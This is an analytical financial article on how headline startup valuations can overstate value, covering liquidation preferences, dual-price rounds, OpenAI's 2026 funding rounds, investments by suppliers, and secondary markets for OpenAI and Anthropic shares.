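I would put less weight on the loss of unicorn status than on the difference between large and small companies. A quarter of the sample had a headline valuation of $1.1 billion or less, so a small correction was enough to push a company below $1 billion. The 48% figure counts each company equally. In dollars, the average headline valuation was $4.1 billion and the average fair value $3.2 billion, a gap of 26%, because the largest companies tended to be the least inflated. Uber's $68 billion valuation was 12% too high, Airbnb's $31 billion 15% and Snap's $20 billion 5%. Snap had sold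 its latest investors preferred shares with no liquidation preference. SpaceX was an exception, with a $10.5 billion valuation that was 59% too high.

Square, the payments company, was near the other extreme. In October 2014 it sold 9.7 million shares at $15.46 each, and multiplying that price by all 388 million shares and options gave a valuation of $6 billion. The buyers would be repaid first if Square was sold, and were guaranteed $18.56 a share, a 20% gain, if it listed. Gornall and Strebulaev valued the whole company at $2.2 billion and a common share at $5.62. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money. Because of the guarantee, it had to give the 2014 investors $93 million of extra shares.

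Square's employees had more reason than its investors to care that the headline valuation was high. Around the time of the 2014 round, the company was granting options to buy common shares at $9.11. An employee who subtracted that from the round's price of $15.46 would have expected a profit of more than $6 on each option. Under the model, each option was worth $2.85. Exercising the options immediately at the listing price would have made no profit.

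Generous terms can also hide a fall in value. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after its third failed launch, SpaceX sold shares at $3.88, up from $3.00 the year before. It promised the buyers twice their money back if the company was sold, ahead of every other shareholder. The headline valuation rose 36%, but Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the fair value fell 67%. They don't accuse SpaceX of deliberately inflating its price, and a company short of cash in 2008 may have had no better offer.

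Such prices then appear in fund accounts. After a 2015 round at the betting company DraftKings, the fund manager John Hancock reported DraftKings' newest preferred shares and its common shares at the same price, though Gornall and Strebulaev estimated that the preferred shares were worth 35% more.

### How far the argument holds

Preferences lapse when a company lists, and most very successful companies do list. The model allows for this by giving a $1 billion exit a 65% chance of being a listing, but the estimated overstatement depends on that assumption. The median was 37% in the main results. It fell to 23% when Gornall and Strebulaev assumed that companies always choose a sale or a listing, whichever suits common shareholders, and rose to 48% when they assumed that every exit above $1 billion is a listing and every smaller one a sale. Adding debt worth a tenth of the company lowered the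 median to 25%. Headline valuations therefore seem to run high, but the exact amount is uncertain.

A second objection is that the protections are worthless if the company does well. WhatsApp's headline valuation in January 2013 was $1.6 billion, 60% above the model's fair value of about $1.0 billion. Facebook bought it the following year for $22 billion, and at that price the terms of the last round could hardly affect how the money was divided, so the overstatement turned out not to matter to shareholders. This doesn't make the calculation wrong, because nobody could be sure of that sale in early 2013, and a fair value has to account for bad outcomes too.

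Bad outcomes were common enough. By February 2018, 51 of the 135 companies had listed, sold themselves or failed, on average 18 months after their last round. Gornall and Strebulaev sorted them into fifths by exit value as a share of the last private valuation:

| Fifth of exits | Average exit value, as a share of the last valuation | Average overstatement in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 9% | 113% |
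| Second | 57% | 69% |
| Third | 92% | 71% |
| Fourth | 119% | 68% |
| Best | 322% | 43% |

The model identifies the worst failures and the biggest successes, but it doesn't separate the three groups in the middle. The table is also weaker evidence for the fair values than it looks. Struggling companies have to offer investors better terms to raise money, so generous terms would go with poor exits even if the model had mispriced every company. The table does support treating unusually generous terms as a warning about the business.

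The model also assumes that later rounds don't shift value between existing investors. In practice, an investor who is first in line to be paid today may be second after the next round. *A Valuation Model of Venture Capital-Backed Companies with Multiple Financing Rounds* (2021), by the same two economists, accounts for later rounds and covers 37,000 rounds at 19,000 companies. Later rounds made little difference to the value of most shares but considerably reduced the value of those with seniority or a high liquidation multiple. The newest preferred shares were still worth 56% more than common shares on average. The figure for the 135 unicorns was the same, but the match may be luck because the newer sample is so much broader, and the test isn't independent because the economists were testing their own model.

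The study's numbers need care when applied to the AI companies of 2026, because its funding rounds end in early 2017 and the press reports the price of a round but almost never its terms. I suspect the leading AI companies' terms are more like Uber's than Square's, since investors competing to get into a company are in a poor position to demand a ratchet. If so, contract terms add something like 10% or 20% to the largest AI valuations. A veto over low-priced listings could make the overstatement much larger. Gornall and Strebulaev calculated that such a veto would have raised Uber's overstatement from 12% to 52% and cut its fair value from about $61 billion to $45 billion, with no change in the headline valuation.

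### One round, two prices

Sought-after AI startups can now also reach a high headline valuation without special contract terms. They sell shares to a favoured lead investor at one price, sell more at a much higher price within days or weeks, and announce only the valuation from the second sale.

Aaru, which uses AI to simulate how consumers behave, sold the same equity at two prices in late 2025. Temkin, in *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices*, reported that the venture firm Redpoint invested a large part of its money at a valuation of $450 million and a smaller part at $1 billion, the valuation at which other investors joined. A December 2025 trade report, Daily Research News' *Further Funding for Consumer Simulation Platform Aaru*, gave the valuation as "up to $1 billion", which was more careful than most reports.

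If, hypothetically, the lead had invested $40 million at the lower price and $10 million at the higher one, it would own 8.9% plus 1%, or 9.9%, for $50 million, ignoring dilution between the two steps. Its average entry valuation would be about $506 million, roughly half the headline.

The gap can be wider. Starcloud, which wants to build data centres in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a $1.1 billion valuation. Benchmark had bought the first part of the round at a $250 million valuation days before the rest closed, according to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*.

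Nobody has a good count of these deals. *The Art of the Two-Step*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, cites 20 in six to twelve months in the records of Carta, whose software keeps startups' shareholder registers, with more of them towards the end of 2025. One investor told Newcomer that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months had two prices, and six other early-stage investors gave similar estimates. Twenty is a tiny number in a market that closes well over ten thousand deals a year, but the two accounts could be compatible, because Carta sees only its own customers and the investors were describing the most fashionable part of the market.

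In June, Brendan Foody, who runs the AI company Mercor, publicly accused Sequoia of the practice. He said he had seen about six such rounds in six months, and that founders gave employees and small investors the higher price as though it were the only one. Shaun Maguire, a Sequoia partner, replied that it had happened about five times in his seven years there. He said other investors will pay more for a hot company than Sequoia will, so the company charges them different prices (Temkin, 2026, *Mercor’s Brendan Foody Calls Out Sequoia, Accusing It of ‘Dual-Pricing’ Valuation Tricks*).

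This argument has some merit, because the second group of buyers did pay the higher price, and a founder may sensibly give a discount to an investor whose name attracts customers and staff. If the discount is a fee for the lead's help, the higher price could be the better guide to what the shares are worth. But it could also be what the keenest investors paid to get in. Gornall and Strebulaev's method can't settle the matter because it assumes that the newest price is fair. Applied to Aaru, it would start from the $1 billion valuation and not use the $450 million one.

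Foley & Lardner say that news between the two sales could justify a jump, and they advise anyone offered the higher price to ask the earlier buyer what changed. Serval, which makes AI software for IT helpdesks, announced a $75 million round led by Sequoia at a $1 billion valuation, and attributed the price to 500% revenue growth since its Series A. But the Wall Street Journal found that Sequoia had taken part in an extension of that Series A only days earlier, at a valuation of less than $400 million. The growth had presumably happened by then, so it wouldn't explain the jump unless the parties had fixed the lower price long before the extension closed.

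Sequoia has since led another round in Serval, which raised $150 million at a $3 billion valuation. That is three times the announced valuation and more than seven times the lower one, before dilution.

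## OpenAI's $122 billion round and the money behind it

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed $122 billion to its latest funding round, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. At least $55 billion of that money was not due until later, and $35 billion of it depends on conditions that OpenAI may never meet. Amazon and Nvidia, which committed most of the money, also sell OpenAI computing power, so part of their investment will return to them as revenue.

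### The price, round by round

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, about double its February valuation (Fortune, 2024). Its valuation has since risen about eightfold.

| Round | New money | Pre-money valuation | Post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | about $150 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | up to $40 billion | $260 billion | $300 billion |
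| March 2026 | $122 billion | $730 billion | $852 billion |
| Autumn 2026, still open in early December | up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | up to $1.27 trillion |

In rounds this large, the price can be many months old by the time the money arrives. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed in March 2025 to supply all $40 billion of an OpenAI round, including $10 billion from co-investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank paid $7.5 billion of its own share in April. It paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). That payment depended on a corporate restructuring that OpenAI finished in October, and it was still made at the March price.

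The gap was wider in 2026. SoftBank paid its last $10 billion for the March round on 1 October, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, while OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion from new investors. The size of the October payment therefore did not show what OpenAI's shares were worth that month.

### Who committed the $122 billion

Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion of the round. A wider group supplied the other $12 billion, including about $3 billion from individuals who invested through their banks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round at $852 Billion Valuation*. That group included Microsoft, which did not disclose how much it invested, and asset managers such as BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price.

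| Investor | Committed | Due around closing | Due later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion | $35 billion, on milestones or a US listing |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | unclear | unclear |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion on 1 July and $10 billion on 1 October |
| All others | about $12 billion | about $12 billion, presumably | – |

Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the SEC, sets out the terms of its investment in OpenAI. Amazon had to buy $15 billion of preferred shares on 31 March, and must buy another $35 billion if OpenAI meets specified milestones or lists its shares in the United States, whichever comes first. That second obligation lapses if Amazon has not invested the money by the end of 2028. On the day of the filing, Amazon told the press that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are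 met".

Under the filing, Amazon can also buy any or all of those shares earlier, at any time, for the March price, which works like an option. The autumn round's price per share is about 47% higher, so $35 billion of shares at the March price would now be worth about $51 billion, and Amazon can wait to see whether they rise further. In return, Amazon would still have to pay the March price if OpenAI listed below it, subject to conditions that the published text leaves out.

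SoftBank's commitment was firmer, with fixed dates and only customary closing conditions, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). But SoftBank borrowed the money, starting with a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that it meant to replace with other financing (SoftBank, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). It drew $10 billion for the April payment and another $10 billion in July (SoftBank, *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI*, 2026). For the October payment, it used the proceeds of an $11.1 billion bond sale, the largest high-yield corporate bond issue ever, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026).

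It is less clear when Nvidia paid. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Nvidia and SoftBank had each "put in" $30 billion, but SoftBank had paid only a third of its amount by then, so "put in" doesn't establish that Nvidia had paid in full.

OpenAI received between $37 billion and $67 billion around the closing, depending on how much Nvidia paid at once. SoftBank's later payments brought the total to between $57 billion and $87 billion by October. The upper figure is more likely, because Nvidia reported spending enough on other companies' shares during the year to cover its full $30 billion. Even at $87 billion, OpenAI would have received only 71% of the $122 billion, unless Amazon has paid some of its $35 billion early.

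The conditional money also raised the headline valuation. The $852 billion figure adds the full $122 billion to the $730 billion pre-money valuation, so it counts shares that OpenAI had not yet issued. Counting only the money that arrived around the closing, at the same share price, gives a valuation of $767 billion to $797 billion.

### When the supplier is also the investor

Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a startup, and the startup spends that $10 billion on the chipmaker's products, which cost $3 billion to make.

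1. The chipmaker pays $10 billion and records the shares as an asset worth $10 billion. Buying them does not reduce its profit.
2. The startup announces a $10 billion round and a new valuation based on the price the chipmaker paid.
3. The startup orders chips and pays for them with the $10 billion. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of gross profit.
4. The chipmaker has its $10 billion back, less the $3 billion it spent on production, and it still owns the shares. The startup has the chips and no more cash than before the round.

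In effect, the startup paid for the chips with its own shares. How much this distorts the chipmaker's results depends on whether it could have sold the chips to someone else. If other customers would have paid cash for them, the investment didn't raise the chipmaker's revenue, and the shares cost it the $10 billion in sales it gave up. If nobody else wanted the chips, the investment created the sale, and the shares cost the chipmaker only $3 billion.

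In the second case, the chipmaker can afford to overpay. If investing wins it an order that adds $2 billion in profit, it can pay $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion and break even. The valuation then applies that inflated price to every share, so a company worth $80 billion is reported to be worth $100 billion. Gornall and Strebulaev's study of unicorns found that protective contract terms can also inflate the headline figure, but a supply contract can do so even if the shares carry no special protections.

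On the day Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI, it also signed a contract to supply the company with cloud services. OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon listed the commitment among the highlights of its first-quarter results. Nvidia had announced in late 2025 that OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems.

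Critics worry most about what happens in a downturn. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier and almost as much as it spent buying back its own shares (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). An analyst she cites calls the company "double exposed". If AI developers cut their spending, Nvidia would lose sales while its stakes in those developers lost value. Some critics also doubt the prices paid for AI developers' shares. Amazon and Nvidia supplied two-thirds of OpenAI's $122 billion round, and SoftBank, which was building data centres with OpenAI, already owned about 11% of the company and gained on paper from any higher price. Investors with no such interest bought at most $12 billion of shares, or 1.4% of the company.

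OpenAI argues that it buys computing power because people use its products. In March it reported more than 900 million weekly users and revenue of $2 billion a month. It also listed suppliers that were not among the round's named investors, including Google, Oracle, AMD and CoreWeave, so it evidently doesn't buy only from shareholders. Amazon could point out that its chip business had already passed $20 billion in annualised revenue, while OpenAI's use of Amazon's Trainium chips builds up only from 2027.

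Amazon's and Nvidia's investments can't explain most of OpenAI's orders, which supports the companies on one point. The Information reported in July that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data centre commitments, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The two companies' $80 billion would cover only about 12% of that, so most of the money has to come from elsewhere.

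The autumn round is some evidence that Amazon and Nvidia did not badly overpay at the March price. If they had, OpenAI should have struggled to match that price with other investors, but by November it had raised at least $11 billion at a price almost 50% higher. Two facts weaken this evidence: the new round was also hard to fill, and one likely group of investors was again negotiating to supply computing power.

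### Revenue, losses and cash

OpenAI's valuation has risen more slowly than its revenue. At the end of 2024 the company had revenue of $1 billion a quarter, so its $157 billion valuation from that autumn was about 39 times annualised revenue. In March 2026, when revenue was $2 billion a month, the multiple was about 36. By the end of September annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, so the $1.25 trillion valuation was 25 times revenue.

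That last figure depends heavily on one strong quarter. Deutscher calls the $50 billion a 77% increase over a year, but that would put annualised revenue at $28 billion in autumn 2025, more than OpenAI reported for the following March. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that annualised revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter, which fits the other figures much better. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also described a slow first half and faster growth after a model launch in June. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, so buyers in the autumn round are paying about 36 times this year's expected sales and 12 times next year's.

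OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, including pay in shares, the Financial Times reported. Anthropic, its closest rival, lost $567 million in the same period. Anthropic's figure comes from a listing prospectus, but OpenAI has not published its accounts.

The Information put OpenAI's cash burn, or how much more cash it spends than it takes in, at $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The $85 billion total is about what the March round brings in without Amazon's conditional $35 billion. On those forecasts, OpenAI could operate until the end of 2027 with little new money.

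However, the forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending stayed the same, the cash burn would be $75 billion instead of $40 billion. OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres amount to more than six times its forecast revenue for 2027. In February it told investors that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion in total on computing by 2030. Its sales can't pay for that yet, so the valuation at which it can sell shares directly affects how many of its plans it can carry out.

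### The autumn round and the postponed listing

OpenAI at first seemed likely to go public in 2026. It confirmed in June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with the SEC. Within weeks there were reports that it might wait until 2027, with chief executive Sam Altman holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. Shares in SoftBank and several banks fell on the news (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In August, chief financial officer Sarah Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027.

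Altman gave a different reason in September. He told Fortune that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" and that market conditions were not the cause (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) described the company as putting safety first amid concern about the pace of AI development. Altman had also backed a call from Anthropic's chief executive to slow that development.

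The two explanations can both be true. Friar's remark shows that OpenAI was already planning on 2027 before Altman publicly gave safety as the reason, so safety probably wasn't the only reason. But price alone doesn't explain the delay. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by mid-September investors were offering a $1.2 trillion valuation in a private round. That was well above the $1 trillion Altman had reportedly wanted, but OpenAI, which thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, still chose to wait.

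OpenAI then sought to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but some investors objected to the price, and in October it settled for $1.25 trillion before the new money. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that Coatue, an American investment firm, and investors from the United Arab Emirates led the round, which OpenAI pitched as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing. OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE at the time.

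Investors wired about $11 billion on 6 November. CNBC put the total at $15 billion six days later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), but the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion in December. The higher number may include money promised but not yet paid. OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion and gave investors more time. Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026) quotes a financial adviser who said that none of his wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. In March, individuals had put in more than $3 billion.

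The $1.25 trillion valuation is based on sales of about 1% of the company, at a price that left part of the offer unsold. On an exchange, unsold shares would push the price down, but in a private round the company can keep its price and wait for more buyers, as OpenAI is doing.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the latest timetable for the listing. The delay matters financially because a US listing would oblige Amazon to pay its remaining $35 billion, nearly twice what OpenAI is trying to raise in the autumn round.

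### What each round's investors could have realised

Dividing $1.25 trillion by the valuation at which an investor bought exaggerates the gain, because every later round issued more shares. A better estimate compares each round's post-money valuation with the next round's pre-money valuation and multiplies the steps together. For an investor from October 2024:

(260 ÷ 157) × (730 ÷ 300) × (1,250 ÷ 852) ≈ 5.9

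| Bought in | Valuation at purchase | Simple ratio to $1.25 trillion | Estimated paper multiple | Cash from a listing or sale of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $157 billion | 8.0 | 5.9 | none |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | 4.2 | 3.6 | none |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |
| Autumn 2026 | $1.25 trillion | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |

The true multiples are probably somewhat lower, because the calculation leaves out the shares OpenAI issues to employees. The calculation also assumes that an investor from any round could sell at the autumn price, but OpenAI is having trouble selling even the remaining $5 billion to $9 billion of new shares at that price.

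Until OpenAI lists, its investors can get cash only through a tender offer or a private resale. A fund that bought in October 2024 and hasn't sold can report a TVPI of nearly 6 on the holding but a DPI of zero. SoftBank is in a less comfortable position because it must pay interest on the money it borrowed while its gain remains on paper.

If OpenAI listed in the first half of 2027 and existing holders agreed to the usual lock-up of about six months, they could not start selling until the second half of the year. Large holders would need much longer to sell their stakes. SoftBank has paid $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $160 billion at the autumn price. By comparison, Anthropic's entire listing in November raised a little over $100 billion.

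## The resale market for OpenAI and Anthropic shares

In 2026, prices on the resale market, where shareholders can sell before a company goes public, often implied valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic quite different from those in their funding rounds. In early April, days after OpenAI announced its $852 billion valuation, buyers were bidding about 10% below that valuation for its shares, while bids for Anthropic's shares were more than 50% above its last round.

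### Who can sell, and what the buyer gets

OpenAI (2025) requires its written consent for any transfer of its shares, direct or indirect, and Anthropic (2026) requires its board's approval. Many startups also have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. The buyer has to wait while the company decides, which can take 90 days or longer, according to the PitchBook report *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026).

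The routes around these restrictions differ mainly in what the buyer ends up owning.

| Route | Who sells | Who sets the price | Main cost to the buyer | What the buyer owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender offer | Employees and others the company admits, often up to a cap | The company, with the buyers | The share price | Shares |
| Broker or online platform | Any holder who gets the company's consent | Buyer and seller | Commission | Shares |
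| SPV | The SPV's manager | The manager | Upfront fee and a share of profits | An interest in the SPV |
| Forward contract | A holder who can't transfer shares yet | Buyer and seller | Commission, and the risk that the seller never delivers | A promise of shares later |
| Token | The firm that issues the token | The issuer at first, then traders | Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices | A claim on the issuer |
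| Listed fund | Anyone who holds the fund's shares | The stock market | Annual fee and any premium over the fund's holdings | Shares in the fund |

The indirect routes exist largely because most people cannot buy the shares directly. Notice.co (2024), a data provider, reported in December 2024 that Anthropic allowed no direct transfers and that buyers were using SPVs and forward contracts instead. An SPV needs the company's approval only when it joins the shareholder register. Its manager can then sell interests in the SPV, including to a second SPV, without the company necessarily knowing. On Caplight, a private-share data platform, trades through single-layer SPVs have exceeded direct purchases in value so far in 2026, according to Zheng and Wilkins.

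### The cash that employees received

Tender offers have produced the largest confirmed payouts at both companies.

| Date | Company | Shares sold | Valuation | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank |
| Spring 2025 | Anthropic | several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | outside investors |
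| Early 2026 | Anthropic | less than investors had offered to buy | $350 billion | outside investors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | about $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

OpenAI's current and former employees have received about $15 billion from share sales in under two years, equal to 1.2% of the company's autumn valuation. Carta counted about $1.7 billion of share sales by private-company employees in all of 2025, though its data cover only its own customers. Because OpenAI's offers went to staff, they added little to the DPI of the venture funds that hold most of the investors' shares.

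More than 600 people sold OpenAI shares in October 2025, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026). Those 75 received about a third of the $6.6 billion total. The $852 billion valuation in the headline dates from March 2026, while the October sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion (Sharecast News, 2025).

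OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in that offer, so more than a third of the allowance went unused. In Anthropic's 2026 offer, investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from anyone with at least a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), citing The Information, says that employees there also sold less than the maximum, perhaps because some expected a better price after a listing. Zheng and Wilkins list the offer at $5.5 billion, which looks like the middle of the planned range rather than the amount sold.

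Employees who kept their shares did well on paper. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's offer used the same valuation as the February funding round. That valuation corresponds to the $259.14 a share listed by Forge Global, a trading platform. By late May, Forge Global was listing a new round at $589.01, 2.3 times as much. Employees who sold OpenAI shares in October 2025 gave up a similar gain, because the autumn 2026 price is roughly double what they received, after adjusting for new shares. But they received cash, and nobody could have known at the time that the next price would be higher.

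Anthropic's first buyback offer was much smaller. People with at least two years' service could each sell up to 20% of their holdings, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that OpenAI used its own money to buy employees' shares in August 2026, after relying on outside investors in its earlier offers. The buyback turned part of an earlier funding round into pay for employees, and it cost about $7 billion in a year when OpenAI was forecast to burn $45 billion. Outsiders would probably have paid the $852 billion valuation, since resale prices had implied about $908 billion in July, so OpenAI probably bought the shares slightly below the market price.

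### What a void sale means

Both companies warn that they will not recognise a sale they haven't approved. OpenAI's notice, published in July 2025, covers SPVs, tokens and forward contracts as well as ordinary sales, and says an unapproved deal may invalidate the underlying shares. Anthropic's notice bars SPVs from acquiring its stock at all.

Anthropic's notice dates from February 2026 but caused alarm in May, when people noticed that it named eight unauthorised firms, including the well-known platforms Hiive and Forge. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) pointed out that many people, and even institutions, might think they owned Anthropic shares when they didn't. Forge and Hiive both said that they moved shares only with the company's approval, according to Quartz (2026). By mid-July Anthropic had removed every name except Unicorns Exchange, though it says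 that removing a firm does not mean it approves of it. Anthropic has also softened the wording. The version that Quartz quoted said that anyone selling Anthropic shares to the public was likely either committing fraud or offering something that might have no value, while the current version mentions only the possible lack of value.

The risks of investing through an SPV depend on whether the SPV is on Anthropic's share register. If it is, the investor has a claim on an SPV that owns shares, and the main risks are a dishonest manager and fees. If it isn't, the SPV may own only another party's promise, and a void transfer further up the chain could leave everyone below it having to sue an intermediary.

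Zheng and Wilkins think companies are unlikely to cancel shares that SPVs already hold, because the legal work would be arduous. They expect companies to screen new buyers more strictly instead. OnlyCFO, a finance newsletter, points out that many SPVs apparently bought Anthropic shares from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange that had invested early in the company. Anthropic would also have difficulty reconciling a blanket ban on SPVs with those purchases.

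US authorities brought several fraud cases in 2025 against fund managers accused of taking millions of dollars for shares they never owned in companies such as Anduril, a defence technology firm. Zheng and Wilkins expect more cases after SpaceX's lock-ups end, because investors will then ask for profits that some managers can't pay.

### A doubling in price after two layers of fees

Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into an SPV that invests in a second SPV, which holds the shares. Each manager charges 5% upfront and 20% of any profit, measured against the money that came into that manager's SPV. These rates are illustrative, and some managers also charge an annual fee.

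1. The first manager takes $5,000 and passes on $95,000.
2. The second takes 5% of that, or $4,750, and buys shares with the remaining $90,250.
3. The share price doubles, and the shares are worth $180,500.
4. The second manager's profit share is 20% of $180,500 − $95,000, or $17,100. That leaves $163,400.
5. The first manager's profit share is 20% of $163,400 − $100,000, or $12,680. The investor receives $150,720.

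| | Direct purchase | One SPV | Two SPVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that buys shares | $100,000 | $95,000 | $90,250 |
| Value after the price doubles | $200,000 | $190,000 | $180,500 |
| Investor receives | $200,000 | $172,000 | $150,720 |
| Price rise needed to break even | 0% | 5.3% | 12.2% |

The investor keeps about half of the gain. If the price doesn't change, the investor loses 9.75% to the two managers' fees.

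A high entry price can reduce an investor's return even more than the fees do. Buyers often pay more than the last round's price, but press reports measure a company's rise from that round. If the second SPV had paid 25% above the round's price, about the premium on Anthropic shares in July, and the press then reported that the share price had doubled since the round, the investor would receive about $127,600, a gain of 28%.

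### Listed funds and tokens

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed fund, which holds shares in private companies or interests in SPVs that own them. The fund's manager reports the value of these holdings per fund share, known as net asset value, but the fund's shares can trade far above or below it.

When the price of an ordinary exchange-traded fund rises above the value of its holdings, large traders can deliver more of the underlying shares to the fund, receive new fund shares and sell them at a profit, which pushes the price back down. This is hard to do with OpenAI shares. Most listed funds that hold private companies therefore have a fixed number of shares, and a rush of buyers pushes up the price. Short sellers could in principle bring it back down, but they have to find fund shares to borrow and can lose heavily if the rush continues.

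The most extreme premium came in April 2024, when Destiny Tech100, a New York-listed fund with stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies, traded above $100 a share, more than 20 times its last reported net asset value of $4.84. By the autumn, the shares had lost most of that price. The fund's holdings hadn't collapsed, so the loss came almost entirely from the shrinking premium. A large premium can be rational because reported values may be months old and too low, but no plausible error in those values explains a multiple of 20.

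A token is a digital record that its issuer promises will track the value of a share. Its holder normally has no vote and no right to see the company's accounts. The token's price can also drift from the share's value, because it depends on the supply of tokens and on how much traders trust the issuer. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that tokens sold without their consent breach their transfer rules, so the issuer may hold nothing of value.

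### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Brokers' quotes changed a great deal over the year.

| Date | OpenAI: implied valuation | Compared with last round | Anthropic: implied valuation | Compared with last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | $765 billion | 10% below | $600 billion | 58% above |
| July | $908 billion | 7% above | $1.2 trillion | 24% above |
| Early September | no comparable quote | – | $1.3–1.4 trillion | 35–45% above |

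Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (Parmar, 2026) reported that in April institutional investors were trying to sell about $600 million of OpenAI shares through the broker Next Round Capital and had found no buyers, while other clients had $2 billion ready for Anthropic. Claw Times, which summarised the article, added that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were offering OpenAI shares to wealthy clients without taking a share of the profits. Banks have little reason to make that concession when shares are scarce.

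One market participant quoted by Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform, blamed bad news from the first quarter, including slower growth, departing executives and Elon Musk's lawsuit. Demand for OpenAI shares recovered over the summer, but five buyers were still looking for Anthropic shares for every two looking for OpenAI's.

Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*, that almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares. By September, buyers generally needed at least $25 million, and often $50 million or more, to get Anthropic shares, but only $500,000 to $1 million to get OpenAI's, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million*. One broker estimated that demand for Anthropic shares was three to five times supply. This left smaller investors who wanted to invest in Anthropic with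 the indirect products that the company was warning them about.

### How much trading lies behind a quote

Resale valuations are based on even smaller blocks of shares than post-money valuations are. Next Round's $600 million of unsold OpenAI shares was less than 0.1% of the company. Caplight saw about $1.5 billion of interest in Anthropic between the start of April and early September, enough to buy roughly 0.1% of the company at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

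Registered interest doesn't always lead to trades. Hiive had registered more than $1.6 billion of demand for Anthropic shares by April, but its trades in all companies came to only $3.5 billion in the year to June. A buyer can also register with several platforms, so the same request may be counted more than once. The brokers who supply the quotes earn commission on trades, so they stand to gain from reports of a busy market.

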